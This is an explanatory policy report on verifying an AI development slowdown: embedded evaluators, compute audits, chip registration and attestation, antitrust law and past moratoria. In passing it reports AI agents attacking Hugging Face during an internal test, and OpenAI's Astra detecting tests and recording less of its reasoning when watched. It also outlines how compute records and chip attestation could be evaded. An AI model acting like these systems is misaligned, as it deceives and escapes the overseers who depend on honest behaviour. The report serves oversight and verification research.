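What inspectors would have to check depends on the rule. A cap on research computing power would require them to know what every chip is doing. A waiting period would require the date each model finished training and a record of which models researchers used afterwards. A complete stop is simpler to check because any large training run would break it. Safety cases are the hardest to check because inspectors would have to judge whether an argument about safety is right.

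### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures could happen while a company's own staff are using the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a check just before release could not have prevented the attack. The danger also depends on factors such as whether the company monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm, which a tester can't learn from the model alone.

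In September, Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Both described the access as similar to an employee's, but they have since set quite different terms.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to its systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

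OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It assigned a specific task to each of Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. For example, METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

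| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Material about agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | No prior approval needed | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
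| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for the findings |

Both evaluators may tell readers how the removals affect their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

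Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

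The rule about conversations could keep Apollo from reporting serious problems. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

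Anthropic's terms look better, especially compared with its earlier ones. For the separate October assessment of its research speed, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The new categories are much narrower, but "model architecture" could still cover a lot of what outsiders would want to know, and thezvi thinks neither company is providing the full access it promised.

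Anthropic also says, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to sell services based on Claude, so it would have more to lose than METR from a damning report.

None of these evaluators has the specific job of checking a slowdown. METR's team at Anthropic could probably find out whether the company had postponed its next training run, which outsiders can't do. But OpenAI's assessors have agreed to study alignment and safeguards, so they might never see how much computing power goes to capability research.

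Evaluators may also be unable to verify what matters most, which is whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when there are no settled methods for measuring this. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Its testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Cotra's objection is a serious problem for safety cases, but less of one for a cap on computing power, because an evaluator can count chip-hours without understanding the model's intentions.

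### Computing records, incident reports and staff

Larsen and Dean argue that almost every kind of slowdown needs audited computing records. Without them, a company could obey the rule on some of its chips and break it on others. An auditor would first check that the hours in a company's log for a month equal the number of its chips multiplied by the hours in that month.

Small errors in such a log can hide a large training run. The largest known data centre, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, provides about 1.08 billion H100-hours in 30 days. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. An auditor who accepted a 3% discrepancy could miss a training run of that size.

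A company could also misreport what its chips are doing. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of computing power is idle because chips are spare, out of service or newly installed. A company under a 15% cap could increase its capability research by almost half if it secretly used those chips. Electricity records would help to catch this, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. Capability research labelled as safety research would be harder to spot, because both can use the same amount of electricity. The scheme is still a proposal, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

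Incident reports may reveal that an unreleased model exists, though a secret project that has no incidents would have nothing to report. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have qualified, unless the state relied on a separate provision about models that deceive their developers.

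Employees are more likely to know about such a project. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who notices an undeclared training run may not qualify. The EU's broader whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

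Whistleblowing can be a strong deterrent when many people know a secret, even if each is unlikely to report it. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 50 people, it falls to 39%. Colleagues tend to share loyalties and fears, so the real chances may be lower. The chances will also fall as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know.

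### Counting chips and checking how other countries use them

Governments trust each other less than companies do, and they can't easily put evaluators in each other's laboratories. But their checks don't have to be perfect. In the earlier example of two states, a one-in-three chance of discovering a secret race in time was enough to make cheating unattractive.

Some of the tools for checking a slowdown already exist. Epoch AI estimates the size of the biggest data centres from satellite images and building permits, without needing the owners' help. Large cooling systems and power lines are hard to disguise. But satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building or what they are computing, and a developer could spread its work across many smaller sites.

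Counting chips is easiest at the factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they use. An agreement could require these companies to register every chip before it leaves. Finding the millions of chips already sold would be much harder. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper end of that range is many times the number Meta used to train Llama. China also makes its own chips, so it would have to agree to the same counting in its factories.

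A registered chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the secret key that identifies it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for this. No treaty yet lets one country inspect another's AI data centres, though inspectors have long done similar work at nuclear sites.

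Finding out what the chips are doing is still mostly a research problem. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a record of the model weights it is working on. The developer would keep a full account of its training, and an inspector would rerun small parts of the training to check that the account matched the records.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a secret run used 3% of a country's registered chips, checking 99 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run used 0.1%, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling works only for registered chips, and only if nobody has tampered with the records.

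Tampering could undermine checks that rely on chips to report what they are running. Nvidia's recent chips can produce a signed statement about their software and settings, which is meant to reassure customers who rent them. The processors that work alongside the chips hold keys that make these statements trustworthy. In 2025, researchers extracted those keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, in an attack called TEE.fail. A government tampering with chips in its own data centre would have far more money and unlimited time.

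Inspectors could instead watch the network. Pretraining usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while serving customers mostly needs fast connections within a rack. Limiting the connections between racks could therefore prevent a large pretraining run without stopping ordinary use. But much of reinforcement learning consists of a model writing out attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. As developers shift more computing power to reinforcement learning, a limit based on network traffic will miss more of the training that makes models dangerous.

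Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that states could eventually verify an agreement by combining six largely independent methods, which rely on features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. They also warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. For an agreement in the next year or two, governments would probably have to rely on satellites, purchase records, spies and site visits, which are better at detecting a huge training run than a new algorithm.

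### When an agreement to slow down is a cartel

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to spend no more than 15% of their computing power on capability research, they might be trying to prevent a catastrophe, but they would also be competitors agreeing to delay better products.

In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it does any good. They might weigh the effects of an agreement to limit research, but good intentions would not be enough to justify it. In 1978, an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

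Regulators have also acted against companies they believed had agreed to slow innovation. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the biggest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those companies, which held back technology that would have protected people, AI developers would be holding back a danger. That difference would help them defend a slowdown to the public, but it doesn't give them a clear legal defence.

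EU law specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers could argue that a deliberate slowdown improves their products by making AI safer, but it would be awkward to claim that it promotes technical progress.

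American companies have several possible ways round the problem:

- Congress could pass an exemption for agreements that an agency has approved.
- The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if officials supervise it.
- The companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge their plan. This wouldn't stop private lawsuits.
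- They could set technical standards together. A 1993 law protects some joint research and standard-setting from the harshest treatment, but it is unlikely to cover a promise to do less research.

A law that sets the limit is the safest solution under antitrust law, because a company that obeys it isn't making an agreement with its rivals. Companies are allowed to lobby together for such a law. Each can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic says it has. Publicly offering to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, because the US Federal Trade Commission has treated an invitation to collude as unfair competition even when nobody accepted.

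### Who is bound, who checks and what happens to cheats

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

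The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The evaluator assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. So a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended. Gan adds that the accord contains no penalties.

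Other instruments go further:

| Instrument | Who is bound | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Evaluators the companies choose, and their own boards | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | State officials, mostly using the companies' own reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
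| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| Amodei's five principles (a proposal) | Frontier developers in the US | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | A block on training or using a model |

California's fine is tiny compared with what a developer can gain by cheating. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic $2.6 billion in a single quarter, which is 2,600 times the maximum fine for one violation. The law works mainly by making companies publish their safety rules and follow them. The state also has other laws, and in November it sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that it says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

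The EU's maximum fine is larger, but it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. For Anthropic in 2026, 3% of the previous year's $4.6 billion turnover would be about $140 million, while 3% of turnover at its latest annual rate of $67 billion would be $2 billion. The maximum fine for a company growing this fast therefore always lags behind what the company stands to gain. The EU's power to take a model off the European market may be the greater threat.

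Of these four proposals, only Amodei's is meant to slow development directly. It includes the 60-to-90-day wait for new models. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his fifth principle ties the speed of development to progress on safeguards, so an authority could block a model's training or use if its capabilities had passed a threshold and its safeguards hadn't kept up. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they have followed the rules.

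thezvi agrees with those last two points, but doubts that the required risk reports and tests would have much effect. He doesn't see how a law could specify a report that an uncooperative company couldn't game. He also notes that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its actual decisions. The proposal gives officials a power to block models, which would solve part of this problem, but they would still need evidence good enough to justify using it.

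Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban would be easier to explain to voters than a slowdown, but someone would still have to decide when a model under development was about to become superintelligent.

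Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of some federal AI law, as Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. In December 2025 he also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

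### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to win rules that it can afford and smaller competitors can't. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's newest proposals have also been poorly received outside his company.

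The economics behind the charge are sound. A $10 million-a-year audit is a trivial expense for a company with revenue of $67 billion, but it would take a tenth of a start-up's revenue of $100 million. Large companies also have the staff to help write the rules.

Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest requirements. Thresholds like this address the complaint about small start-ups fairly well. Waiting to use a new frontier model also sets back the leading companies most, because they have the most to gain from using it.

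The thresholds don't protect a company that is large enough to be covered but still behind. If everyone has to slow down, the leaders may keep their positions for longer, and a rule based on their existing practices would suit them best. Capture could also happen gradually, as evaluators come to depend on the companies for access and future jobs. OpenAI's arrangements include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which should help. These concerns don't show that the danger is invented. Congress could share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives and have somebody else write the rules.

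### A moratorium that held

Scientists have slowed their own research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins, or genes from viruses that cause cancer. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules for most of the work, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976.

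The moratorium had no inspectors, but it had several advantages. It covered a short list of experiments, so everyone knew what was forbidden, and it lasted only about seven months. The scientists could end it in a practical way by matching each kind of experiment to a level of laboratory containment and using bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab. Most of them depended on public grants, which a funder could withdraw. A biologist who cheated would have gained little by keeping the result secret, and publishing it would have exposed the breach.

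AI developers lack most of these advantages. A company can profit from a secret model by using it for research, without publishing anything. Private investors provide the money, so no public funder can cut it off. Researchers also don't agree on which training runs are dangerous or what would make them safe, so it is much less clear when a pause should end.

The biologists' own restraint weakened once there was something to win. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing other laboratories to clone the gene for insulin, and they used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved alternative. Genentech had opened the year before to sell products made with the technique.

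A large secret AI project is easier for regulators to find than forbidden recombinant DNA experiments were. A biologist could do those experiments in an ordinary laboratory, while a frontier training run still needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Regulators will have this advantage at least until better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with far fewer chips and much less electricity.
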